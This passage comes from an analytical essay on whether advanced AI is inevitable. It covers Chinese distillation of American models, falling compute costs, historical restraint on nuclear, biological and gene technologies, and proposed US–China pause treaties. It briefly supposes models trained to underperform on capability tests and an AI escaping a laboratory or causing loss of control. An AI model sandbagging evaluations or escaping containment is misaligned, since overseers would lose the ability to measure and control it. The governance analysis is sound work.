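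The agencies also dispute the best-known evidence that frontier AI is getting cheap. DeepSeek quoted a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model, and the agencies object that this leaves out the cost of the data it got through distillation. They are right that the price of one training run is a poor guide to what a newcomer would spend. However, their account of the distillation has a problem with its dates. They say DeepSeek distilled a list of American models for V3 and another model, R1, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025.

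China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards and of trying to keep a monopoly on computing power. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. It also claimed that American firms distil Chinese models, and at least one has. Thinking Machines used output from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. Moonshot's licence allowed this, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid it for their own models.

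The ministry mostly defends distillation as normal and legitimate, which does not rule out that a good deal of it has happened. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

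### Would followers slow down if the leader did?

The inevitability argument depends more on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation than on whether distillation is fair. In *How to pace the US frontier*, an AI Futures Project proposal, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. If they are right, a leading country can slow down alone without simply losing its lead to a rival.

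*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post, argues the opposite. It accepts that training on the output of frontier models gives a new model a good start in learning to reason, but denies that this is the main source of Chinese progress and expects Chinese laboratories to manage without it.

Suppose a follower is three months behind and normally advances as fast as the leader, and the leader then stops for a year. The follower can keep learning from the leader's existing models, so it catches up after three months. Its progress over the other nine months depends on how fast it can advance alone. If it can't advance alone, it stalls at the leader's level. At half its normal speed, it ends the year four and a half months' progress ahead, and at full speed it ends nine months ahead.

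In the middle case, the leader would keep its place if it slowed to half speed instead of stopping. Partial dependence is therefore a much better argument for one country slowing down than for one country adopting a long moratorium.

A short, steady lag doesn't show whether followers depend on copying the leader, because independent work at the same speed from a later start would produce the same lag. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that copying a leader's innovations or distilling its models can help a follower catch up, but that the follower needs innovations of its own to move ahead. If followers have moved ahead in some area, that would be strong evidence that they don't depend entirely on the leader.

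Everlyn and colleagues rate Seedance, from the Chinese company ByteDance, as the best video-generation model in the world. ByteDance had no better video model to copy, and it is not one of the six accused companies. But video is a narrow field, and success in it may not carry over to building a model that does AI research.

The timing of Kimi K3.1 Pro also suggests a good deal of independent work. Moonshot published the model's weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, which left little time to collect Fable 5.1's answers and train on them, so much of the development must have come earlier. But Moonshot could have learned from earlier Claude models, and the American agencies say it took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

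Chinese companies probably differ in how much they depend on distillation. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their other businesses. It noted that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies, but the September advisory names Alibaba. If the explanation is right, cutting off distillation would hurt Moonshot much more than ByteDance, and China would still have a company that could continue development.

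The clearest test would be to cut off access to American models and see whether China's lag grew. *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (Parekh, 2026), a commentator's newsletter, reports that in November Washington and the American laboratories moved to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation (training on another model's answers) at the same time. If the lag stays near three months for the next year, either Chinese developers can advance on their own or the blocks don't work. If it grows, it will be hard to separate the effect of losing chips from the effect of losing the models' answers.

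The evidence so far best fits the view that Chinese companies depend partly on American ones. They do original work and have led in at least one field, but they have much less compute for experiments, and an American pause would deprive them of results they now get with little effort. Nobody has measured how fast they would advance alone. Lifland and colleagues' proposal could also weaken the effect they hope for. One version would require American companies to use perhaps 70 per cent of their compute to serve outside users, and to publish the code and results from another 25 per cent reserved for safety work. Companies trying to catch up would have weaker models to learn from than in a race, but more access to them.

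### Falling costs

The number of possible builders also depends on how much compute a given capability requires, which falls as algorithms improve. Imagine a system that today would take the whole of Colossus 2 three months to train. A site the size of Horinger has about one-fourteenth of that capacity, so it could train the system in three months once the required compute had fallen by a factor of 14, or 3.8 halvings. A site a tenth of Horinger's size, which would cost about $640 million at the same price per unit of compute, would have to wait for a factor of 140, or 7.1 halvings. The halving times in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how much depends on them:

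| Required compute halves every | Horinger-sized site can train it after | Site a tenth as large can train it after |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.9 years | 3.6 years |
| 1 year | 3.8 years | 7.1 years |
| 2 years | 7.6 years | 14.3 years |

A developer willing to train for nine months instead of three would need only a third as much capacity, which would bring the dates in the middle row forward by about a year and seven months. Better and cheaper chips would also shorten the wait. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be a small fraction of Nvidia's output, but close to the entire world's stock at the end of 2025.

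Falling costs don't by themselves enable more actors to build the most advanced systems, because the leading developers keep advancing too. If the largest site kept doubling in size every seven months, it would be about ninety times larger by the time a Horinger-sized site could train the system in the middle row. That much growth is unlikely, given what AI companies already spend, but by then the leaders would probably have built much more advanced systems than that one.

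Whether late builders matter depends on why advanced AI is attractive or dangerous. If its value comes mostly from being ahead of rivals, a state gains little by building in 2030 what its rival had in 2026. If a certain level of capability is enough to cause loss of control, a late builder is as dangerous as an early one, and the number of actors able to cause it grows every year.

The United States and China could probably prevent anyone else from building the most advanced systems for some years, because no other country has comparable compute. But as the cost of building such systems fell, their agreement would have to cover more and smaller data centres, or slow that decline. A halt to frontier development might slow it somewhat on its own, since much of the research that makes AI cheaper is done in the laboratories that would stop.

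## Valuable technologies that were given up, delayed or limited

People who think advanced AI is inevitable often argue from history as well as strategy, saying that nobody has ever given up a technology this valuable. One clear exception would refute this claim, and there are several. It is harder to say whether the exceptions are a good guide to frontier AI, which several rivals want and which earns money at every stage of its development.

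### Two searches for cases

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, has compiled about 160 candidate cases in which people delayed a technology, declined to build it or abandoned it after development. He warned that many needed much more investigation. He rated each case for how strong the restraint was and how well the case might apply to AGI, and called those ratings subjective.

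*Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay on a survey of possible cases of technological restraint, includes some weak examples. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years because nobody had thought of it, not because they rejected it. The essay attributes the early decline of electric cars to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but batteries that stored far less energy than a tank of petrol seem enough to explain it. Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, is a better example of a choice, though it is hard to see what use the bomb would have had. A case counts against the inevitability argument only if somebody could have built the technology, had a strong reason to want it, and still held back.

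Maas thinks people underestimate how often valuable technologies are given up, delayed or limited. They remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties, but a project cancelled at the planning stage leaves few records, and later observers tend to assume it would never have worked.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, used a narrower definition in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, which looks for cases where an actor could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would not fall directly on that actor. The researchers gathered ideas by brainstorming, asking other people and reading, then chose promising cases and planned to ask the same questions about each. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists the three cases they investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials)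 and others they did not, including airships and fracking.

This definition leaves out the main selfish reason to hold back from superintelligence, which is that losing control of it would harm the builder too. Restraint for other people's sake should be harder than restraint for one's own safety, so the cases are a demanding test in this respect, though in other respects they are less demanding than they look.

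AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) includes a case study of geoengineering, specifically cooling the planet with reflective particles. The study estimates a direct cost of $1 to 10 billion a year and a worldwide benefit of $1 to 10 trillion a year by mid-century. But it estimates that a large country acting alone would gain only about $10 billion a year, 1% or less of the worldwide benefit. Opponents have restrained the technology mostly by discouraging research. Before 2006 a taboo kept the number of scientific papers to one or two a year, and since 2010 researchers have twice tried and failed to hold outdoor experiments.

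Restraint on geoengineering is weakening. A three-day summit in Reykjavik in October 2026 drew more than 250 people (Heatmap, *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland*, 2026). It is also unclear how much anyone has given up. AI Impacts considered the risks of geoengineering much smaller than those of unchecked climate change, but climate models disagree even on whether some regions would get more or less rain (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026). *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (Gruener, 2026) says that after six decades of papers, nobody knows whether the world could ever use sunlight reflection responsibly.

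AI Impacts considered a scenario in which the United States moved a fifth of its electricity, about 800 million megawatt-hours a year, from coal to nuclear power. If better regulation made nuclear power $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal, the country would save $16 billion a year and avoid about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. The $20 figure is doubtful. The essay *let go of the nuclear retrofuture* argues that nuclear power fell behind because solar panels and batteries improved enormously while it didn't get much cheaper. Both this explanation and the one that blames regulation may be partly right, since engineers can't learn to build reactors cheaply in a country that hardly builds any.

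Italy went further than the United States and closed all its reactors after a referendum in 1987. In September 2026, its Senate gave final approval to a law that prepares for the return of nuclear power, though no construction can start yet, according to ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026). Italy held back for nearly four decades, but it kept some of the benefits of nuclear power by importing a lot of electricity from its neighbours' reactors.

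In a human challenge trial, doctors give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them, which is faster than waiting for them to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimated that such trials could have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by two months and saved the United States $0.8 to 1.8 trillion. The estimate assumes that researchers could have finished preparing by July 2020, but AI Impacts also reports that preparation takes at least eight months and typically more than a year. Preparation that began in March 2020 would therefore have lasted until at least November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. Ethical caution probably caused some of the estimated two-month delay, but far from all of it.

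AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reviews the three studies and gives the best reason to doubt them, which is that nobody knows how much of the value any one actor could have captured. It also explains why the restraint worked. Regulators and ethics boards are blamed if they approve something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they lean towards refusal. A company has to obey them, but the United States and China have no regulator above them, so weapons are a closer comparison for those two states.

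### Nuclear weapons

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He then raised the possible number for the 1970s to 25 (Gard, 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). He was arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests, so this was a warning about what could happen without one rather than a neutral forecast. Sixty-three years later, nine countries have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

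The Verfassungsblog essay counts roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, most of which ended without a bomb. If nine of them led to today's arsenals, 71 to 76 per cent did not. The count overstates how many states came close, because it includes some that only considered a programme, but Sweden and South Africa both made substantial progress.

Sweden began nuclear weapons research soon after the Second World War. It was neutral and close to the Soviet Union, it had its own uranium, and in the 1950s its military commander publicly argued for a bomb. Engineers designed its civilian reactors partly so that they could supply plutonium for weapons. The governing Social Democrats were split, with the party's women's federation strongly opposed, so the government put off the decision and allowed research that it said was for protection against nuclear attack.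 The case for a bomb weakened during the delay. By the 1960s, officers could see that paying for one would leave less money for aircraft and conventional forces, and planners thought the United States would probably help Sweden in a war with the Soviet Union anyway. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968.

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given all of them up. Its white minority government was isolated abroad and feared the Soviet-backed forces in Angola, and by 1989 it had six bombs. The threat eased as the cold war ended and Cuba agreed in 1988 to withdraw its troops from Angola. The new president, F. W. de Klerk, also wanted to restore foreign relations, and he ordered engineers to dismantle the bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme to the public in 1993. Many historians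 suspect that he also didn't want to leave the weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

Both countries gave up the bomb when it had lost much of its value to them. Neither did so while it believed its survival depended on the weapon, as the great powers believed theirs did. The United States started its programme for fear of a German bomb and continued after Germany's defeat. The Soviet Union would not accept an American monopoly. Britain and France doubted they could always rely on American protection, and China had faced American nuclear threats and later fell out with Moscow. Sweden could hope that a stronger country would protect it, but there was no stronger country to protect the United States or the Soviet Union.

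The great powers have limited their nuclear arsenals without giving them up. The world's stock fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to 12,187 in January 2026, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) by SIPRI, a research institute in Stockholm. SIPRI expects the number to start rising again. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026, and China's arsenal is growing faster than any other country's.

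Critics of an AI pause make the nuclear record look worse than it is by leaving out the countries that gave up their weapons programs. But Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter on attempts to control technology, that non-proliferation depends more on political pressure than on law. Much of that pressure came from countries that kept their own bombs. The closest equivalent in AI would be for the United States and China to prevent everyone else from building superintelligence, which would not require either country to give it up.

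### The Baruch Plan

The one serious attempt to stop the great powers' nuclear race came in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. American officials and scientists proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous stage of nuclear work. Countries could then use nuclear energy without having the means to make weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version to the United Nations in June, adding that violators would be punished swiftly and that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape punishment.

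The two sides disagreed above all about who should go first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would give up its bombs only once the control system was working. The Soviet Union would therefore have to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had their weapons. Moscow proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and setting up controls afterwards, and it insisted on keeping the veto. That would have left Washington without its bombs before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building any. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

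*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews the lessons that writers on AI have drawn from nuclear history. Zaidi and Dafoe see the years just after the Second World War as a rare period when great powers seriously discussed avoiding an arms race. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

It is hard to know whether a fairer plan would have succeeded. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan, and his spies were already supplying details of the American bomb design. The United States tested two bombs in the Pacific during the talks. Both governments were preparing for the talks to fail, which made failure more likely. A fairer offer might have tested Soviet intentions, but Stalin's behaviour suggests that he wanted his own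 bomb almost regardless of what was offered.

The United States and China can both already build very capable AI models, so in that respect an agreement today would start from a more equal position than the Baruch Plan did. But China has much less compute, and it could see a freeze on the number of chips as a way to preserve an American lead, much as Moscow saw Baruch's plan.

### Biological weapons

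In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States had been developing these weapons since the Second World War, and its tests had shown that they could infect people over large areas.

His reasons were mostly strategic. Germs act slowly and depend on the weather, and they can spread to the army that uses them. The United States could already deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Biological weapons were also much cheaper than nuclear ones, so an American programme might have shown poorer countries a way to threaten the United States. He also faced political pressure, because the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had turned many people against chemical and biological warfare.

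In the terms of the worked example with two states, pausing was the best choice here whatever the rival did. This contradicts premise 3 for that weapon, but only because American leaders thought the weapon added little to what they already had.

The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

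Critics of an AI pause are right to cite this case, in which a great power hid most of its cheating for well over a decade. Some Soviet officials apparently believed that the Americans were cheating too, and without inspections nobody could prove them wrong. Yet the United States did not restart its weapons programme when it suspected a breach, and the Soviet Union gained no visible military advantage from continuing its programme. Cheating did little harm to the country that complied because the weapon gave little advantage over a nuclear power. A state that believed its rival was secretly building superintelligence could not assume that the cheating would do it so little harm.

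The convention has also had some effect on other countries. Sandberg thinks the strong taboo against biological weapons still reduces their spread, although he expects the risk to grow.

### Genetic engineering

In 1973 researchers in California showed that they could cut a gene out of one organism and copy it in another. Some biologists worried that a bacterium with the wrong gene might spread a cancer or resist antibiotics. In July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off the most worrying kinds of experiment. Nobody could enforce the request, but scientists appear to have complied.

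The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to let most of the work restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments and a continued ban on the most dangerous. The US government turned these terms into guidelines the following year and relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1982 patients were using human insulin made by engineered bacteria.

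Asilomar shows that competitors can stop together when they share a fear, although the community involved was fairly small. The experiments required specialist skills, and most of the scientists depended on public grants and on publishing their results, so anyone who broke the pause would have had trouble getting credit. The scientists also gave up very little, because a pause that everyone observed left them in much the same order in the race to be first. The large profits from genetic engineering were still in the future, whereas AI companies would be pausing in the middle of commercial competition.

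Limits on altering human embryos have lasted much longer. Many countries forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, because the changes could pass to all later generations and a mistake would affect people who never agreed to the risk. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to protect them from HIV. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

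He had broken the norm without starting a race. Demand was low, partly because parents who carry a genetic disease can usually have doctors test several embryos and choose a healthy one. Sandberg similarly argues that bans on human cloning have succeeded because hardly anyone wants it. Commercial incentives could become much stronger if editing ever allowed parents to choose traits such as intelligence.

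Restricting funding was less effective at stopping research. Since 1996, US law has barred the federal government from funding research that destroys human embryos. Sandberg notes that private money continued to support work on embryonic stem cells, and that some American states funded it to keep researchers from moving abroad.

### The cases compared

| Case | Value to the actor at the time | Substitute | Who could build it | Could others see cheating? | Who paid for restraint | How long it held |
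|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden's bomb | High in the 1950s, lower by the mid-1960s | Conventional forces and likely American help | Perhaps a dozen industrial countries | Partly, at reactors | Sweden, though it saved money | Since 1968 |
| South Africa's bomb | High until the late 1980s, then low | Peace in the region and better foreign relations | A growing number of countries | Partly; it hid its bombs for a decade | South Africa, which gained diplomatically | Since about 1990 |
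| The great powers' bombs (Baruch Plan) | Very high | None that they trusted | One country in 1946, five by 1964 | Poorly in 1946 | The Soviet Union would have paid first | It never began |
| American biological weapons | Modest | Nuclear weapons | Many countries | Hardly | The United States, at little cost | Since 1969 |
| Soviet biological weapons | High enough to break a treaty | Nuclear weapons | Many countries | Hardly | Nobody, because the programme continued | It never began |
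| Gene-transfer experiments (Asilomar) | High for science, uncertain for business | Waiting a few months | A small number of laboratories | Usually, on publication | The scientists, about equally | About seven months |
| Edited human embryos | Low for most parents | Testing and choosing embryos | Many laboratories and clinics | Often only after a birth | Families whom testing can't help | Decades in many countries, with a breach in 2018 |

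The entries on value and visibility are judgements, and historians could dispute several of them. Still, the column on substitutes fits the outcomes best, since each actor that held back for a long time had another way to get most of what it wanted. But a substitute was not enough by itself. The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and still built biological ones.

Being able to see what a rival was doing mattered less than one might expect. The United States gave up biological weapons although it couldn't tell whether the Soviet Union had. A state that would hold back whatever its rival did doesn't need to watch the rival. Monitoring matters most in a trust game, where each state will hold back only if it believes the other will too. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't arrange such monitoring for atomic weapons in 1946.

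Having few builders didn't guarantee success either. The Baruch Plan failed when there was only one nuclear power, and the difficulty was that another country badly wanted to become the second.

Sandberg uses a wider set of examples to identify when bans work. They tend to succeed when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, and when one authority makes the decisions. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and out of sight, or have strong reasons to want it. In the 1990s, for example, the US government tried to limit the export of strong encryption and failed, largely because the code was easy to copy. Frontier AI has features of both groups. Training the largest models takes enormous data centres, but many people want the results, and a finished model is as easy to copy as any other file.

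### Are these cases a fair guide to AI?

One objection is that researchers looking for restraint will find it. Maas collected cases of delay and abandonment, and AI Impacts chose cases that looked promising, so neither list can be used to estimate how often valuable technologies escape control. This is a sound objection to any claim that restraint usually works, but a handful of good cases can still refute the claim that it never works. The nuclear programmes are closer to a fair sample than the other cases, because historians have tried to count every country that considered the bomb, including those that built it.

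However, the countries in that sample that went without nuclear weapons often had a protector. Sweden expected American help, and countries such as West Germany and Japan had formal American protection. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea faced dangerous enemies without a protector they fully trusted, and they built the bomb. The United States and China are in the same position with AI, which should worry advocates of an AI agreement.

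Another objection is that many of these technologies weren't worth having, so giving them up wasn't really restraint. Biological weapons were unreliable, human cloning had few customers, and reactors were expensive. This is partly true, and the Verfassungsblog essay accepts that governments sometimes stopped because they thought the technology unworkable or too costly.

One way to tell whether a state gave up something valuable is to see whether another state with similar information pursued it. Italy closed its nuclear reactors, while France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power. Nixon rejected germ weapons, but the Soviet Union spent heavily on them. Some governments wanted these technologies, so rejecting them was a real choice. Sweden also knew that nuclear weapons worked when it decided not to build them.

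The objection is also compatible with states giving up some forms of AI, because a technology that looks valuable at first can prove poor on closer inspection, as biological weapons did to American planners. Governments might likewise decide that an uncontrollable superintelligence would be a bad weapon, and reject it without feeling that they were making a sacrifice. But that conclusion is harder to reach in time with AI, because each new model so far has been useful.

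The objection that none of these technologies was as broadly useful as AI is much harder to answer. Maas acknowledges that past restraint was easier when a project took a long time, had an uncertain reward and produced nothing profitable along the way. A nuclear weapons programme earns no money before it produces a bomb, and arguably none afterwards, whereas an AI company can sell each model it develops on the way to superintelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* made the same point about nuclear power, whose benefits take far longer to arrive than those of an AI system that a company can train and release within a year. He expected this difference to make AI regulation harder to pass.

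Nuclear physics and genetics, like AI, are broad technologies, and societies restricted parts of them while using the rest. Sweden has nuclear reactors but no nuclear weapons, and countries that forbid the creation of gene-edited babies still allow diabetics to use genetically engineered insulin. Both fields had a recognisable step that people could forbid, such as making weapons-grade material or placing an edited embryo in a womb. Frontier AI has no such agreed step. AI Impacts points out that a half-built nuclear plant is easy to identify, while a data centre training a dangerous AI might look much like one updating a search engine.

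In none of these cases did a great power permanently give up a weapon that it considered decisive and that its main rival could also build. Missile defence probably comes closest. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their defences against long-range missiles very small, partly because effective defences on one side would have driven the other to build more missiles. The treaty lasted thirty years before the United States withdrew. The Verfassungsblog essay includes several American plans for defences in space among the projects that risk and treaty commitments helped to stop. But the technology of the time didn't work well, so both countries were giving up only an uncertain advantage, and they kept the missiles that they relied on to deter an attack.

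Limits on AI may also have to meet a higher standard. Sandberg observes that none of the bans he studied was watertight, and for most technologies that was tolerable. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people. AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case rules as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough. An agreement could do a great deal of good by delaying superintelligence for decades and still fail badly the first time somebody broke it.

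## What an agreement to hold back would have to contain

Premise 4 of the inevitability argument is that no workable agreement could stop rivals from building advanced AI. Whether an agreement could work depends on its terms, and four recent proposals contain most of the terms people have suggested.

The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty that would halt progress towards superintelligence until people could build it safely, which might take decades. MIRI wants a halt because it thinks catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods (*Summary*, 2026).

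The AI Futures Project calls the detailed scenario in *AI 2040* (2026) Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes four institutions, some modelled on nuclear ones, that would supervise frontier AI without halting it. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Goldstein and Salib focus mainly on how to get Beijing to agree. They argue that China will refuse any deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual deal.

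### What to limit

An arms agreement has to separate what it forbids from what it allows. In 2023 the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examined 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves, and identified two features of a technology that make this harder. The first is that its military and civilian uses look alike, so inspectors have to look closely to tell them apart. The second is that it is used throughout the economy and the armed forces, so inspectors who look closely will learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

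Long-range rockets became easier to limit as their military and space uses separated. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, largely because Soviet missiles and space rockets shared boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in hardened silos and the space rockets had grown larger, so the United States could tell them apart from above and stopped demanding inspections. Anti-satellite weapons became harder to limit as satellites spread into commerce and ordinary warfare. A craft that could repair a satellite could also wreck one, and three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed.

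Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of both problems a dead zone. The only agreement they found there was the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and they expect AI to end up there too. This is a strong argument against a treaty on military AI, but a weaker one against a limit on frontier AI, because a cap on the size of training runs would stop a hospital's next model as well as an army's. Inspectors wouldn't need to know what either was for, but everyone would also give up civilian benefits. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their data, so they have little direct evidence about limits on chips.

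In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies their work to AI and places frontier computing between missiles and biotechnology. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, spies and soldiers. Even companies that want to slow down haven't decided what to measure. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) note that the industry has no agreed standard for "paced" development.

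**Training compute** is the easiest thing to count. Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need no approval. The cap is severe: by Belfield's figures, GPT-4 took twenty times as many operations as it allows, and the usual threshold for extra scrutiny is a hundred times higher than the cap.

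A developer could get around the cap by using its operations more efficiently. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could stay under the cap and still train a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today. The treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they think the cap would soon be useless without these restrictions.

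Developers could also get around the cap by splitting training across many small sets of chips. Under the draft, anyone could keep up to 16 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, without monitoring. One such set would need two years to reach the cap, but a hundred working together would need about a week if slow connections between them didn't cause delays. The draft forbids linking sets for this purpose and restricts research into training across scattered sites. It also caps the further training of existing models at 10^23 operations. However, as Daley points out, letting a finished model reason for longer can add new abilities without further training.

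One of the draft's assumptions, made in August 2025, may be out of date. It was that existing models probably couldn't do much to advance superintelligence just by running, so limiting training was enough. A year later, according to Leicht, researchers were finding that their models helped them build new ones faster and faster. A treaty signed now would probably also have to limit what existing models do, which Scher and colleagues say would take more invasive controls.

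**Measured capability** is closer to what people fear. But nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do, so a test reveals a breach only once the forbidden model exists and somebody could steal it. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests. Lifland and colleagues suggest keeping some tests private and using the results to adjust limits on compute.

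**Automated AI research** could turn a small lead into a huge one, because each model could help build the next. Lifland and colleagues propose that companies use a model for this research only if it finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months. A nine-month wait would allow at most six rounds of models helping to build their successors in five years, however fast the models worked. A company could cheat by passing research off as ordinary programming, or by updating an old model and claiming it was still the same one.

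States would lose least by giving up **military uses**. The staged plan that accompanies the MIRI draft starts with a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Vaynman and Volpe also favour limits on behaviour for technologies in the dead zone. A state could keep such a promise for years while preparing to break it, and its rival might not find out until the attack. The promise also would not prevent loss of control, since an AI could escape from a laboratory that had never used it as a weapon.

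### The other terms

The proposals differ just as much in what they offer and what they demand:

| Term | Scher and colleagues | AI Futures Project | Belfield | Goldstein and Salib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | Large training runs and the research that would undermine the cap | At first all new training, later runaway automated research | Frontier training without approval | The pace of frontier AI |
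| Who joins | The United States and China, then everyone | The United States and China, then everyone | The United States and its allies, with adversaries last | The United States and China |
| Relative position | One cap for all, with a veto each for the two powers | China gets close to the frontier | The United States and its allies lead | China isn't left second for good |
| What members gain | Monitored chips, existing AI and exempted uses | Shared research and fast growth | Advanced chips and a share of the benefits | For China, relief from throttling |
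| How long it lasts | Until members meet safety conditions | Superintelligence arrives in 2040 | Standing institutions | While safety work catches up |
| Cost of leaving or cheating | Loss of large chip clusters, and possible attack | The newest computers are within the rival's reach | No more imported advanced chips | For China, throttling |

### Who has to join, and why they would

A halt by one country would not delay advanced AI for long. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and by one measure the gap has since shrunk to about three months. They think a joint American and Chinese halt might last a couple of years before someone else reached the frontier, so they want every country to join eventually. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept the terms without signing,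 as it already does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The main reward for joining is access to chips. The MIRI draft would let members own and trade AI chips under supervision, while outsiders could not buy the chips or the machines that make them. Belfield proposes a similar Secure Chips Agreement, which would let a country import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. He points out that each of the nuclear-related goods under comparable export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

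In the worked example with two states, W (the winner's advantage) is 1 and C (the harm from a catastrophe) is 2. A state that breaks a joint pause is certain to win if no catastrophe happens, so it gets 0.7, compared with 0.5 for keeping to the pause. Suppose that losing access to chips cuts its chance of winning in that case to q, while the risk of catastrophe stays at 10 per cent. It then gets 0.9q − 0.2, which is less than 0.5 if q is below about 78 per cent. A pause could therefore hold even if a state that broke it still had a 75 per cent chance of winning if no catastrophe happened.

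This threat works best against countries that import their chips. China is building its own supply chain, so the threat loses force there every year. The United States faces the weakest pressure, because its companies own most of the chips and its government controls many of the exports.

Goldstein and Salib want to use the same kind of pressure on China. Washington already restricts China's access to chips and is trying to stop distillation. If Beijing expects such measures whatever it does, it gains nothing by agreeing to slow down. Washington would therefore have to promise to lift some of them in return, which would speed up a rival it has spent years trying to hold back. The threat also gives Chinese companies another reason to build the supply chain that would make the next threat ineffective.

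### Would a freeze lock in the leader?

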